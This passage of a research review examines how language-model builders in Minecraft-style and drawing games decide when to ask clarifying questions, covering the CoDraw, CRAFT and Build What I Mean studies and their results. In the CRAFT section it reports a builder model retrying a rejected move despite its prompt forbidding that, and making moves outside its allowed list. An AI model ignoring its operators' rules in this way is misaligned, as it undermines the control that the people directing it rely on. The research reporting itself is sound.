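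Zhang and colleagues got better results by asking models whether the clues were sufficient to rule out every other answer. This question is closer to what a builder needs to know, since a guess can be right even when the instruction allows other answers. For a large Llama model, the probability of "sufficient" fell from 14% to 3% after an empty exchange and rose to 28% after a real clue. But the method wasn't reliable for every model. For the large Qwen model, the probability fell after real clues too.

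### Asking in a drawing game

Testoni and Fernández let a model ask clarifying questions, which Naszádi and colleagues had not done. They used CoDraw, a game in which one player describes a clip-art scene and another tries to draw it without seeing it.

They first checked whether the drawing model's uncertainty could predict when people asked questions. They used a simple statistical model to rank turns by how likely they were to contain a question, based on the drawing model's uncertainty about which picture to add and about its size, position and direction. The ranking's average precision was 0.188, compared with 0.142 for a random ranking. Average precision is higher when turns with questions are nearer the top. More training made the drawing model more accurate and less uncertain, but its uncertainty did not predict human questions any better.

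*Taking Action Towards Graceful Interaction* (Madureira and Schlangen, 2024) found much the same with another model trained only to act in this game. The model was less certain at turns where people asked questions, averaging 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.53 at other turns. But the two sets of values overlapped so much that even the best threshold would have flagged turns with questions only 22 percentage points more often than other turns.

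Testoni and Fernández then gave their model a ready-made question, "what size is the ___?", and tried several rules for when to ask it. A program supplied the correct answer from the target scene.

| When the model asked | Questions per game | Sizes correct |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 76.9% |
| Where the human player had asked about size | not reported | 77.3% |
| Where a classifier trained on human questions chose to | 1.5 | 80.1% |
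| When its own uncertainty was above a high threshold | 1.1 | 82.4% |
| Above a medium threshold | 2.3 | 86.0% |
| Above a low threshold | 3.5 | 87.3% |

The gap between 77.3% and 87.3% exaggerates the advantage of using the model's own uncertainty, because human players seldom asked about size. In the games where they did, asking at the same points raised the model's accuracy by 6 percentage points, while asking based on its uncertainty raised it by 11. The classifier is a fairer comparison. With the high threshold, the model asked fewer questions than the classifier and still got more sizes right. The classifier's timing was hardly better than asking at random turns.

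The benefit of asking more questions also shrank quickly. Going from no questions to about one per game added 5.5 percentage points, while going from 2.3 to 3.5 added only 1.3. A player whose time is valuable might prefer the medium threshold, or even the high one.

Size is unusually easy to ask about. There are only three options, the answer is one word, and the program always got it right. A builder in Minecraft often needs to know a position, which is harder to ask about and to describe.

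### When the right answer is known

A model's uncertainty may fail to match human questions simply because people ask inconsistently. In reference games, researchers can avoid this problem by comparing the model's uncertainty with its own mistakes.

Ali, Sieker and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty*, showed models three grids of coloured squares and a person's description of one of them. They asked each model five times which grid the description matched, and measured its confidence as the share of times it gave its most common answer. In a separate run, they told the model to ask a question if it was uncertain.

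| Model | Correct without asking | Confidence | How often it asked | Correct without asking, on items it later asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 91% | 99% | 13% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 77% | 91% | 24% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 53% | 88% | almost never | – |

GPT-5-mini tended to ask questions where it would otherwise have made mistakes. It asked on 6% of the easiest items and 17% of the harder ones. The large Qwen model asked on a quarter of the items at every level of difficulty, and on this set it was no less accurate on the items it asked about than on the rest. On a larger set, it did ask about somewhat harder items, where its accuracy was 63%, compared with 71% overall.

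One of the researchers answered all 116 of the large Qwen model's questions. Only 42% of the questions addressed a real problem in the description. Many of the others resembled "Could you please clarify which grid you are referring to?", and for these the researcher gave a clearer description instead of a direct answer. Even with the researcher's replies, the model's accuracy on the 116 items fell from 78% to 74%, a difference of four items, while its confidence rose slightly. Because the model could not benefit from the answers, choosing better when to ask would have helped it little.

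Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a task closer to building, in which a person tells a model which of 24 puzzle pieces to place. They asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 to give each piece a probability of being the right one. Vaguer instructions made the models less accurate and more uncertain. But when the researchers added pieces that looked like the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50% while the models' uncertainty, measured as entropy, barely changed. The models often switched to a look-alike and gave it almost as high a probability as they had given the right piece.

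This kind of mistake matters in Minecraft too, where "the red tower" could refer to two towers. Naszádi and colleagues' builder reacted less reliably to a faulty reference than to a missing colour. A builder that relies on its uncertainty may therefore ask about missing words but still confidently build on the wrong tower.

### Poor calibration or a poor yardstick

The weak results on recorded games have two possible explanations. The models may have been poorly calibrated, so their uncertainty did not match how likely they were to be wrong. Or their uncertainty may have been useful, but the questions human players asked were a poor measure of which instructions were ambiguous.

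Poor calibration is part of the problem. The large Qwen model was overconfident in a task where the right answer was known, and averaging ten networks improved the Minecraft builder's results. Naszádi and colleagues also note that they had little training data and that large networks tend to become better calibrated with more of it.

But good calibration is not enough for deciding when to ask. A builder that reports 70% confidence in every guess and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, yet its confidence can't be used to pick out the wrong guesses. Poelitz and colleagues found a similar problem with GPT-4.1. Its raw probabilities gave an average confidence of 97% when only 53% of its placements were right. Using its stated beliefs instead lowered the average to 55%, but the area under the curve for telling right placements from wrong ones stayed at about 0.65. In the drawing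 game, the model's confidence about size was already within about 10 percentage points of its accuracy on average.

There is also good evidence against using human questions as the standard. In the drawing game, Testoni and Fernández found 2,274 opening instructions that left out the size of a picture. Players asked about size after only 6% of these, and they asked about location after 24% of the instructions that left it out. They could instead guess or wait for the missing detail to come up later.

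*It Couldn't Help But Overhear* (Madureira and Schlangen, 2024) reports a pilot study in which three people saw 90 moments from these games. Half of the moments had led to a question. One person would have asked at 36% of them and another at 85%. Agreement among the three was 0.10, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 0.02 with the original player included. Their average F1 for predicting the original questions was 0.51, about what a coin toss would achieve on this sample. They were reading other people's games, though, and might have agreed more if they had been playing.

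In Minecraft, however, inconsistent human behaviour probably accounts for only part of the gap. Jayannavar and colleagues later judged about 26% of the cases where people had built to be unclear. A perfect detector, which would flag those cases and every instruction that a human builder questioned, would have an area under the curve of 0.87 when judged against what people did. Naszádi and colleagues' builder reached 0.65. The perfect detector's score would be lower if people had also questioned clear instructions, but it would fall to 0.65 only if they had done so often.

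Much of the remaining gap may come from the builder's own limitations. Its F1 was only about 0.35, so it must often have been uncertain about instructions that any person would have understood, and the architect can't resolve that kind of doubt. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, separates it from doubt about the request by having a language model report both its confidence in its next action and its uncertainty about whether the request is complete. The model uses only the second number to decide whether to ask a question. In simulated household tasks, half of them with details missing, this raised the F1 for asking at the right times by 73% on average over a method with a single confidence score.

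The drawing game suggests that a builder could benefit from using its own uncertainty to decide when to ask, even if its questions don't match the ones humans asked. Naszádi and colleagues did not run the equivalent Minecraft test, in which the builder would ask, receive an answer and then build. Their builder was so weak that many of the answers might not have changed what it built.

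## People and language models facing the same ambiguous instructions

Recent language models can write their own clarification questions, so researchers can put a model at the exact point in a human game where a person asked or guessed, and compare the two. Madge and colleagues did this in *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, using about 100 games from the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus. They wanted to know whether people and models ask about ambiguous references, such as "that block" when two blocks would fit.

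### Choosing the moments to test

Madge and colleagues wrote a script that matched, word by word, the reference labels in *MDC-R* with the questions in Thompson, Hunter and Asher's discourse annotation. The merged data pair each ambiguous phrase with any question about the message that contained it.

They then picked out four kinds of moment:

| Reason for choosing the moment | Number |
|---|---|
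| A player asked a confirmation question about it | 218 |
| A player asked a clarification question about it | 182 |
| A phrase could refer to more than one part of the conversation | 24 |
| A phrase could refer to more than one thing in the world | 16 |

At each moment, the researchers gave a model the conversation so far and a text description of the grid. The builder's prompt required a reply in a fixed format, with blocks to add, blocks to remove, a confidence score and a question. A model could therefore ask a question without giving up the chance to build in the same reply. The prompt also required a question, with "MUST" in capitals, if the instruction was potentially unclear or ambiguous.

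All of these moments involved either a human question or an ambiguous phrase. The study had no clear instructions for comparison, so it can't show whether the models asked more questions when something was unclear, and a model that asked at every turn would have had the highest count.

### What people did with ambiguous references

Builders almost never asked about an ambiguous reference. Among the references to the conversation, Madge and colleagues found only one case where the phrase was close to something a player later questioned. Nobody asked in the 16 cases involving things in the world.

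Many of the ambiguities didn't matter. When an architect types "that's perfect", "that" could mean the last block or the whole structure, but the builder waits for the next instruction either way. Other ambiguous phrases came from the builders, in messages like "is this good?" The words "that", "this" and "it" account for 18 of the 24 ambiguous references to the conversation. Madge and colleagues conclude that players mostly left such phrases vague on purpose, to save effort.

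The 16 cases in the world are a better test because they include more literal phrases such as "the red end", but there are few of them. These games contain about one clarification question for every 13 architect messages, so 16 cases should produce only about one question if ambiguity had no effect. The result suggests that ambiguous references did not make people ask much more than usual, but it does not show that people avoided asking.

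The linguists' annotations of the games may also hide some questions about references. In *MDC-R*, Madge and colleagues told them to mark what the speaker meant, even if the builder understood something else. When one architect called a whole pillar "the green block", the builder asked for clarification. But the architect had only the pillar in mind, so a phrase like this may not count as ambiguous. The games were also hard to annotate consistently. In a preliminary check on five games, agreement between two annotators was only 0.43 out of 1. They often disagreed because they had marked slightly different sets of blocks.

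People asked more readily about missing task details, such as the orientation of two orange blocks or the colour of two blocks in a T. When one architect asked for an orange block "below that one", the builder replied, "diagonally or nah?"

### Two guesses that led to rework

In two excerpts, human builders guessed wrong about an ambiguous reference, while a model asked what it meant. In the first, the architect wanted a block on each side of "the previous one", and the human builder had to redo the work. The model asked whether the blocks should go on each side of a green block, which it identified by its coordinates, or "in relation to the vertical stacking process near the center".

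The question is about the right phrase, but a human architect might have found it hard to answer. The players in the original games could not see coordinates, and the second reading doesn't specify a block. The question is also 26 words long, while the architect's correction is six. If the builder had misplaced only two blocks, reading and answering the question could easily have taken the architect longer than correcting the mistake.

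In the second excerpt, the architect asked for "the same thing on the other side", and the human builder's guess led to an extensive revision. The model's question was whether this meant mirroring the blocks in the plane x = 0, which runs north to south through the centre of the grid. A "yes" would have settled both which side to use and whether to flip the shape, but a "no" would have left the builder with most of the doubt. A question was more likely to be worthwhile here because there was more to rebuild, but the architect would again have had to work out what a coordinate meant on the screen.

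Madge and colleagues use these excerpts to show that models can ask targeted questions where people guess. Nobody answered the questions, so the study doesn't show whether asking them would have helped.

### The models' questions where people had asked

The models' questions were less consistent at points where people had asked about a missing detail. For the "below that one" instruction, the model asked whether the new block should continue the same diagonal as an earlier one, which the person had asked in fewer words.

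Madge and colleagues describe the human and model questions as similar for the instruction that didn't specify the orientation of two blocks. However, the model asked about the orientation of the blocks "placed so far" and whether they formed a diagonal from north to south or from east to west, although the prompt already contained their positions. The answer would not have told the builder how to place the two new blocks unless the architect guessed what the model needed.

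Like the human, the model asked about the colour of the two blocks in the T, then also asked whether to remove or replace blocks at three positions. The architect had asked only for new blocks, so the second question was unrelated to the instruction and gave the architect more to read.

### How often the models asked

Madge and colleagues tested four models. The number after the colon is the model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside its network. They also ran the oldest, Llama 2, with two extra prompts. One added "Think step by step", and the other gave a worked example of thinking through an instruction.

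| Builder | Questions asked | Share of 440 moments | Relevant questions in the 16 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human players | – | – | 0 |
| llama2:13b | 276 | 63% | 0 |
| llama2:13b, "Think step by step" | 303 | 69% | 1 |
| llama2:13b, worked example | 327 | 74% | 3 |
| deepseek-r1:8b | 354 | 80% | 3 |
| llama3.2:3b | 278 | 63% | 2 |
| llama3.3:70b | 383 | 87% | 5 |

The paper gives only the number of questions, so the shares are based on the assumption that each model was tested once on each of the 440 moments and asked at most one question each time.

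One person judged which questions were relevant, meaning that they addressed the ambiguity the linguists had marked. For example, when an architect asked for a tower on top of "the red end", Llama 3.3's question about which of two ends was meant counted as relevant.

Even Llama 3.3 asked about the ambiguity in fewer than a third of the 16 cases. If it asked questions as often in these cases as it did overall, it asked roughly 14, and about nine of them were on something else. By the same estimate, the plain Llama 2 model asked roughly 10 questions, none of them about the ambiguity. The differences between models are small enough that chance could explain most of them. For example, if one builder asks three relevant questions and another asks none in the same 16 cases, that is weak evidence that the two differ.

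According to the abstract, the correlation between human and model questions was low, and models asked less than people about uncertainty in the task. But the paper gives no correlation coefficient and doesn't break down the question counts by type of moment, so readers can't check either claim against its numbers.

### Questions that only people asked

Unlike human builders, the models never placed blocks and then asked "like that?" or tried to anticipate the architect's instructions with questions like "same design? just blue?"

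The set-up probably explains part of the difference. The prompt asked for a question when an instruction was unclear, but a builder who asks "same design? just blue?" may have understood every instruction so far and be trying to predict the next one. Each test also ended after one reply. The format allowed a model to place blocks and add "like that?" in the same reply, but the model never had another turn to look at what it had built and respond to the architect.

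This also complicates the comparison at the 218 confirmation moments, which are half of the test. If a model asked what the instruction meant at one of these moments, it asked a question as the person did, but the person had usually built something already and wanted to check it.

Human builders sometimes asked questions that depended on where they were standing, such as "forward to my right or in front of me?" The models had no equivalent questions because they received a list of coordinates and had no body or point of view. Madge and colleagues list this as a limitation, because some of the architects' instructions made no sense without a viewpoint.

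### Whether reasoning makes models ask

Madge and colleagues suspected that asking clarifying questions depends on reasoning, meaning working through a problem in writing before answering, and they conclude that their results support this. Llama 2 asked more questions when the prompt made it think step by step, and two of the three newer models asked more than Llama 2 did under any prompt.

The worked example is a poor test of this idea because it also demonstrates asking. In the example, the architect wants three blue blocks in a row and a red one on top of "the blue block". The written-out reasoning includes the observation that there are three blue blocks, followed by "We must ask a question also." The reply places the blue row and includes a question about which block the red one should go on. A model given this example could ask more often simply by copying it. *PACT* (2026), a study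 of robots that help people with a series of tasks, found that a method using examples in the prompt often kept asking at a high rate, especially when the scene or the person changed.

The builder in the example sensibly places the blocks it is sure of and asks only about the remaining one. It also doesn't ask which way the row should run, which makes no difference at the start of a game. Madge and colleagues do not report how often the models combined building and asking in this way.

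The comparison between models also doesn't clearly show whether reasoning training leads to more questions. The paper defines reasoning models as ones trained specifically to reason, and only DeepSeek-R1 of the four models fits that definition. The paper also counts Llama 3.2 as a reasoning model, but Meta trained both it and Llama 3.3 as general chat models. Llama 2 asked 276 questions, Llama 3.2 asked 278, Llama 3.3 asked 383 and DeepSeek-R1 asked 354. Llama 3.3 was also by far the largest model, so size could matter more than reasoning. A fairer test would compare two versions of the same model, one with reasoning training and one without, using a prompt that doesn't demand questions or include examples of them.

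The cleanest comparison in the study is between prompts with and without "Think step by step", because the model and the rest of the prompt stayed the same. Adding the phrase led to 27 more questions, or about 10%, but only one more relevant question in the 16 cases.

Other results suggest that reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for asking clarifying questions. *Large Language Models as Minecraft Agents*, which appeared before companies began releasing models trained to reason, gives only one demonstration of GPT-4 asking about a missing colour and position. In the puzzle task that Poelitz and colleagues studied, the much newer GPT-5.5 asked so rarely that they could not tell whether it aimed its questions at ambiguous instructions, and the same was true of GPT-4.1. When models in that study did ask, they almost always named the piece they might have confused with another.

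### A builder that could ask but almost never did

*CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026) tested a builder that had to give up a move to ask a question. Three architects, called directors, each see only one side of a target made of toy bricks, so the builder has to combine their instructions. The target stands on a 3 × 3 grid and is up to three layers high. Each turn, one to three directors send a message, and the builder then places a block, removes one or asks for clarification. A game lasts at most 20 turns.

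Language models played every role. Nath and colleagues tried 15 models as directors on 20 structures, but always used GPT-4o-mini as the builder. To measure how well the directors communicated, they made the builder's job easier. A program with access to the target gave the builder up to five moves that would bring the structure closer to the target. The builder had to pick the move that at least one director seemed to be describing, or ask a question if none clearly matched.

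The builder asked at most one question in the 385 to 400 turns it played with each director model, or no more than 15 in about 5,900 turns, although it made a correct move in only about 3,300 of them. Many of the other turns began with a faulty instruction, and in some no useful move was available. But the builder often tried a move that was not on its list, even though it had been told to ask a question if nothing on the list matched.

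In one game, a director asked the builder to remove a large orange block from the bottom layer, but the bottom block was blue and the orange one lay on top of it. The builder followed the instruction literally and tried to remove the bottom block, which the game rejected because there was another block above it. It tried again on two later turns, although its prompt told it never to silently retry a failed move. Asking "do you mean the orange block in the middle layer?" could have exposed the mistake, but it might not have saved the game, because the program recommended placing a different block at that point.

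The design gave the builder reasons not to ask questions. Its instructions were to follow the majority when directors agreed and the most specific instruction when all three disagreed, so it already had a rule for many situations where a person might want clarification. Each question also used one of the 20 turns. The builder had few to spare, even with large blocks that filled two spaces at once, because the structures filled 21 to 25 spaces. Nath and colleagues did not compare games with and without questions, and there were too few questions to estimate how much an answer helped.

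People asked questions much more freely in at least one game of the human version of this task, in which the players talk around a real table. Nath and colleagues print an exchange of about 30 seconds that led to the removal of a single block. The builder asked five clarification questions in that time, including "Right here?" and "This is yellow?", partly because the directors disagreed about a colour. Most of these questions took a second or two to ask and answer, and none used up a turn.

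In a pilot experiment by Bila and colleagues, models could ask questions without penalty and did so on almost every trial with an underspecified instruction, so the researchers added a penalty. Differences in the penalty for asking may therefore explain much of why one builder asked in less than 1% of turns while other models asked at 63% to 87% of the moments Madge and colleagues tested, although the studies also used different models and tasks.

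## Build What I Mean: questions that cost points

Build What I Mean is a 2026 benchmark, or standard test for comparing models, in which a builder loses points for every question it asks. The builder works for two architects in turn. One leaves out a detail only when the context supplies it, while the other often leaves out details that nobody could infer. Bila and colleagues designed the benchmark to find out whether the builder can learn whose omissions it can safely fill in. A builder that notices the difference can save its questions for the second architect.

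### Pia and Lisa

Both architects, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa, follow a script. Each gives 20 instructions for small, separate structures on a 9 × 9 grid. Eight of the instructions are complete, six omit a colour, and six omit the number of blocks in a stack.

A speaker might ask for three blue blocks in front of an existing row, then for two more to the left of that tower, without giving their colour. The builder would usually infer that these are blue too. This kind of inference is always right when Pia gives the instruction, but with Lisa it is right in only 4 of 12 cases. In the other eight, the target has a different colour or a stack one block taller or shorter than expected. The details Lisa does give are always reliable, so the builder has no reason to doubt her complete instructions.

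After finishing each structure, the builder learns whether it was correct and sees the target, so even a builder that never asks questions can find out that Lisa's omissions are risky.

The idea came from a simpler picture game in *Listeners Adapt to Speakers’ Pragmatic Competence*, in which Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues had 96 people work out which of three coloured shapes a speaker meant. Suppose a speaker can send "green" or "circle" but has no symbol for a square, and sends "green" when the pictures include a green circle and a green square. A speaker who meant the circle would have done better to send "circle", so the listener should choose the square. One speaker in the game chose the more informative message in this way, while the other picked any true message at random, which made the inference fail a third of the time. People mostly kept making the inference with both speakers, but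 their confidence fell with the random one and rose with the other. The researchers suggested that in a natural conversation, lower confidence could lead people to ask for clarification.

*The Dynamics of Pragmatics* (Mayn, 2026) describes the human version of the block game that followed. In an early trial, Lisa's omissions were always misleading, and some participants decided she was uncooperative rather than careless. Letting the inference succeed in 4 of the 12 cases made her more believable and stopped builders from inventing a new rule, such as "Lisa always wants a different colour".

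When Lisa omits a colour or a number, the design leaves a builder little to gain by guessing something other than the inferred value, and only asking a question can improve its odds. The inferred colour is right a third of the time, and the rest of the time the answer is one of four other colours. If those four are equally common, each has a one-in-six chance, so switching to one of them halves the builder's chance of being right. For an omitted number, if taller and shorter stacks are equally common, the inferred height, one block more and one block fewer each have about a one-in-three chance.

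### What the models' ratings showed

In the first experiment, the builders were three language models from 2025, and they could not ask questions. Each model played 30 sessions and rated its certainty after every structure, from 1 ("not certain at all") to 4 ("very certain"). The models worked entirely in text, writing the colour and coordinates of each block. The conversation history stayed in the prompt, so they could learn from the feedback.

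All three models gave complete instructions average ratings above 3.85 with both speakers. They were less certain when something was missing, and their ratings dropped more with Lisa. Bila and colleagues report that the gap between the speakers was 0.6 points for GPT-5.1, 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.1 for Claude Opus 4.5. Gaps calculated from this table differ slightly because its ratings are rounded estimates from their statistical model.

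| Model | Rating with Pia | Rating with Lisa | Made the inference with Pia | Made the inference with Lisa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 3.36 | 2.75 | 98% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.92 | 2.62 | 89% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.35 | 3.25 | 92% | 92% |

GPT-5.1 adapted most. Its ratings fell during Lisa's instructions and recovered quickly when Pia took over. Gemini began guessing other colours and heights with Lisa, and some of its mistrust carried over to Pia. Claude's behaviour hardly changed.

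People showed a larger gap than any of the models. Their confidence rose with Pia and fell with Lisa. When the instruction was complete, neither people's confidence nor the models' depended on the speaker. Mayn also found that people carried some of their expectations over from the first speaker to the second. Gemini's lasting mistrust was similar but unusually strong.

At the end of a session, the researchers asked the models to compare the two speakers. The models noticed that Pia was easier to follow but wrongly explained this by saying that Lisa left out more. Both speakers omitted a detail in 12 of their 20 instructions, but they differed in whether the context supplied it. A builder that thinks Lisa just omits details more often has no reason to treat a missing colour in her instructions differently from one in Pia's.

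Bila and colleagues chose these models from a pilot partly because they gave lower ratings when an instruction was incomplete. They left out Llama-3-70B and Grok-4.1, which built about as accurately but were almost always fully certain. A wider sample of models from that time would probably have shown less adaptation.

### The price of a question

The second experiment replaces the ratings with points. A correct structure earns 10 points, an incorrect one loses 10, and each question loses 5. The builder can ask one question per instruction, and GPT-4o-mini answers it in the architect's place.

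A wrong structure leaves the builder 20 points worse off than a correct one, and each question deducts 5 points. Under the decision rule introduced at the start, asking is worthwhile when the chance of guessing right is below 1 − 5/20, or 75%. The threshold is the same when a question takes 15 seconds and a mistake takes a minute to repair.

The inference is always right with Pia, so the builder should never ask her questions. With Lisa, it is right a third of the time, so acting on it earns an average of (1/3 × 10) − (2/3 × 10) = −3.3 points, while asking and then building correctly earns 5.

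Across both speakers' instructions, the inference is right in 16 of 24 cases, or 67%. Because this is below 75%, a builder that cannot tell the speakers apart should ask about every omission.

The rules make it possible to calculate how many points different strategies would earn over a session of 40 instructions. Bila and colleagues do not give these totals, which assume that the builder builds without errors and gets a correct answer to every question.

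| Strategy | Correct structures | Questions | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always infer | 32 | 0 | 240 |
| Ask about every omission | 40 | 24 | 280 |
| Infer until a speaker's first failure, then always ask that speaker | 39 | about 10.6 | about 327 |
| Ask only Lisa about omissions | 40 | 12 | 340 |

To earn the full 340 points, the builder would have to know in advance which speaker was which. A builder using the third strategy doesn't need to know this. It loses 10 points on Lisa's first misleading omission, then asks about the rest. The average of 327 assumes that her misleading instructions come in random order. A builder who learns about the speakers therefore loses few points in this game and scores about 50 points more than one who asks everyone.

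### What the models did with it

None of the three models came close to that score. The points in the last column are again calculated from the published averages.

| Model | Correct structures | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Points per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 73.1% | 0.25 | 0 | about 184 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.6% | 11.75 | 12 | about 166 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.4% | 8.5 | 9.5 | about 225 |

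All three earned less than the 240 points available to a perfect builder that never asks. GPT-5.1 almost never asked, but it built almost 11 structures per session incorrectly, and Lisa's misleading omissions account for only eight of those. Gemini asked about almost every omission from either speaker. It was 12.5 percentage points more accurate than GPT-5.1 but scored lower because it lost about 119 points by asking questions.

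The model lost half of those 119 points on unnecessary questions to Pia. Claude also asked Pia about roughly 8.5 of her 12 omissions, and it asked Lisa only one more question than it asked Pia. Bila and colleagues describe both models as blind to their partner.

The models did at least ask about the right details, since 164 of the 168 questions in the whole experiment were about the missing colour or number. When the architect asked for blue blocks stacked beside a tower of four green ones, Gemini asked how many blue blocks to stack. GPT-5.1 asked that too, and also whether the blue stack should be four blocks tall like the green one. The other four questions were about position, on structures that were comparatively hard to build.

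#### Questions that did not lead to the right structure

Gemini built almost six structures per session incorrectly, even though it asked about practically every missing detail. With correct answers and careful building, it should have got nearly every structure right.

In the first experiment, the models correctly built more than 95% of the structures that had complete instructions. If Gemini did as well here, complete instructions account for less than one of its six errors. The other five or so followed a question, so about one question in five did not lead to a correct structure.

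Bila and colleagues do not report how many answers were right, so the problem could be the answers or what Gemini did after receiving them. Wrong answers are a real possibility, since Whitten and colleagues found a 23% error rate when a language model answered vague questions.

If wrong answers caused all these failures, the 21% failure rate means that a question loses 5 + 0.21 × 20 = 9.2 points on average, rather than the 5 set by the rules. The threshold for guessing then falls from 75% to 54%. Lisa's omissions would still justify a question, but a builder that couldn't tell the speakers apart should always guess, because it would infer correctly 67% of the time. If the failures were instead building mistakes that Gemini would have made anyway, the threshold stays at 75%.

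#### Ratings that did not turn into questions

The ranking of the models almost reverses between the two experiments. GPT-5.1 distinguished best between the speakers when it rated its certainty, but it asked only one question in the second experiment, to Pia. Claude distinguished least between the speakers but earned the most points. Bila and colleagues conclude that a model can detect an unreliable speaker without using that information to decide when to ask questions.

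The strength of this conclusion depends on what the ratings mean. Suppose they rise in equal steps from 1, meaning a 0% chance of being right, to 4, meaning 100%. GPT-5.1's ratings would then correspond to 79% with Pia and 58% with Lisa, so with a 75% threshold it should have asked Lisa but not Pia. Gemini's would correspond to 64% and 54%, so it was right, by its own estimate, to ask both. Claude's would be 78% and 75%, too close to the threshold to predict much. On this reading, only GPT-5.1's behaviour clearly contradicts its ratings. The conversion is arbitrary, though, because nobody told the models that a 3 means 67%.

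The two experiments were also separate. The models gave no ratings while playing for points, so it is unclear how certain GPT-5.1 was when it decided not to ask.

A builder might mistakenly compare the 5 points lost by asking a question with the 10 lost for a wrong structure, forgetting the 10 points that a correct one would have earned. This mistake lowers the threshold for guessing to 50%. Even with that threshold, a builder should question Lisa, because it can fill in her omissions correctly only a third of the time. For the mistake to explain GPT-5.1's behavior, the model would also have had to overestimate its chances of guessing correctly with her.

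### People who could ask but got no answer

Bila and colleagues took their comparison with people from the study that Mayn describes. Eighty people in the UK built the structures with coloured blocks on a screen, rated their confidence and saw the target after each one. They could also type a question if an instruction seemed unclear.

Half of the 80 participants never asked a question. The other 40 asked about 27.5% of Pia's instructions (220 questions) and 37.1% of Lisa's (297 questions). Each speaker gave 20 instructions, eight of them complete, and all the questions were about the incomplete ones. These 40 participants therefore asked about 46% of Pia's incomplete instructions and 62% of Lisa's. Across all 80 participants, the figures are 23% and 31%.

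Bila and colleagues point out that people asked Lisa more questions even though they gained nothing by it, while the models could have gained points but didn't distinguish between the speakers. The difference in the human data is well supported, since Mayn found it after allowing for differences between individual participants and instructions.

But people faced a different decision from the models. Asking a question required only the effort of typing it, and they knew that nobody would answer. The researchers had told them that their questions would help to show how people understand written instructions. Someone who typed "what colour?" still had to choose a colour and build, so the question was closer to a comment that something was missing than to a decision to ask instead of guess.

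The human questions are therefore more like the confidence ratings than like the questions the models spent points on. Both the human questions and the ratings show that people noticed the difference between the speakers. Whether people would have spent their points well is still unknown. Those who asked typed an average of 5.5 questions for Pia, which would have lost them 27.5 points with no benefit.

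People's building choices were also more conservative than those of GPT-5.1 or Gemini. They tried a colour or number other than the inferred one in only 113 of 1,920 cases (about 6%), though 57 of the 80 people did so at least once. They did this more often with Lisa, and more often with numbers than with colours. Guessing a number was less harmful than guessing a colour because a missing number had only three likely values.

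### How much depends on the rules

The ranking of the models depends heavily on the penalty for each question. Before this penalty, GPT-5.1 earned about 185 points per session and Gemini about 285. Gemini asked about 23.5 more questions per session, so it loses its lead once the penalty exceeds about 4.3 points per question. It finished behind GPT-5.1 with the actual penalty of 5 points, but would have finished ahead with a penalty of 4, assuming the models had asked the same questions.

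The best strategies also depend on the penalty for asking a question. If answers are always correct, asking about every omission beats always inferring only when the penalty is below 6.7 points per question. Asking only Lisa beats always inferring until the penalty reaches 13.3 points. A builder that can tell the speakers apart is therefore less affected by a wrong estimate of the penalty.

A real builder would have to make that estimate, because architects don't state a penalty for asking. Bila and colleagues list the fixed, explicit penalty as a limitation. The benchmark deducts 5 points for any question, regardless of its length.

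The results also seem to come from only four sessions per model, since the paper counts 168 questions in total and the average numbers of questions for the three models add up to 42. The accuracy figures fit this, as they correspond to 117, 137 and 143 correct structures out of 160. Even in a sample this small, it is clear that GPT-5.1 tends not to ask questions. But Claude asked Lisa 38 questions and Pia 34, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap of about 18 points between GPT-5.1 and Gemini could also disappear in another four sessions.

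The feedback makes learning unusually easy. After every structure, the builder sees exactly what the speaker wanted without losing points, and a message announces when the speaker changes. In an ordinary game, the architect would have to notice the mistake and explain it. The two speakers are also very different. With 12 omissions, the break-even point is three failures, and Pia has none while Lisa has eight. A speaker who misled the builder two or four times would be much harder to classify, though choosing the wrong strategy for that speaker would also lose fewer points.

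The instructions are simple in other ways. Each is a sentence or two long, and each structure starts afresh, so none is built on top of an earlier mistake. The instructions contain no phrases like "another one", whose meaning depends on earlier turns. This simplicity lets the researchers attribute most errors to the missing detail, but it excludes many of the situations in which human builders asked questions in the Minecraft games.

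### Newer models and other ways of learning a person's habits

The published scores cover only three models from 2025, which stronger ones have since replaced. Newer models can take the test, which is listed in AgentBeats' *Agent Registry*, a directory of tests that outside developers can enter. The registry describes a ranking that favours the builder that asks fewer questions when accuracy is equal. If accuracy always comes first, a builder that asked about every omission and got everything right would outrank one that asked only Lisa and made a single mistake, although under the points system the first would earn 280 points in a session and the second 320.

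Other benchmarks would not detect Gemini's problem. *CLEAT* (2026) trains agents to weigh how valuable an answer is likely to be before asking, and tests them on IN3, a mixture of complete and incomplete instructions. Its agent asked a question for 85.6% of the incomplete instructions and chose correctly between asking and answering for about 84% of all instructions. Some competing methods asked about incomplete instructions roughly as often but made noticeably worse choices overall, because they also asked when nothing was missing. By that standard, Gemini's questions to Pia would count as correct, since her instructions were incomplete. Build What I Mean also requires the builder to consider who left the detail out.

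Lisa's omissions also follow no pattern, so a builder can learn from experience that it should ask her questions, but it can't learn to predict what she means. Many people are more consistent. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* introduces CAPA, a benchmark for programming assistants in which a user's requests are ambiguous in ways that recur from one session to the next. The assistant has to recognise the pattern from earlier sessions and produce the intended program with as few questions as possible. A similar architect in the building game would always want the second tower one block shorter than the first and never mention it. A builder could stop asking about the height after the first time or two.

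## An assistant that infers the building from the player's actions

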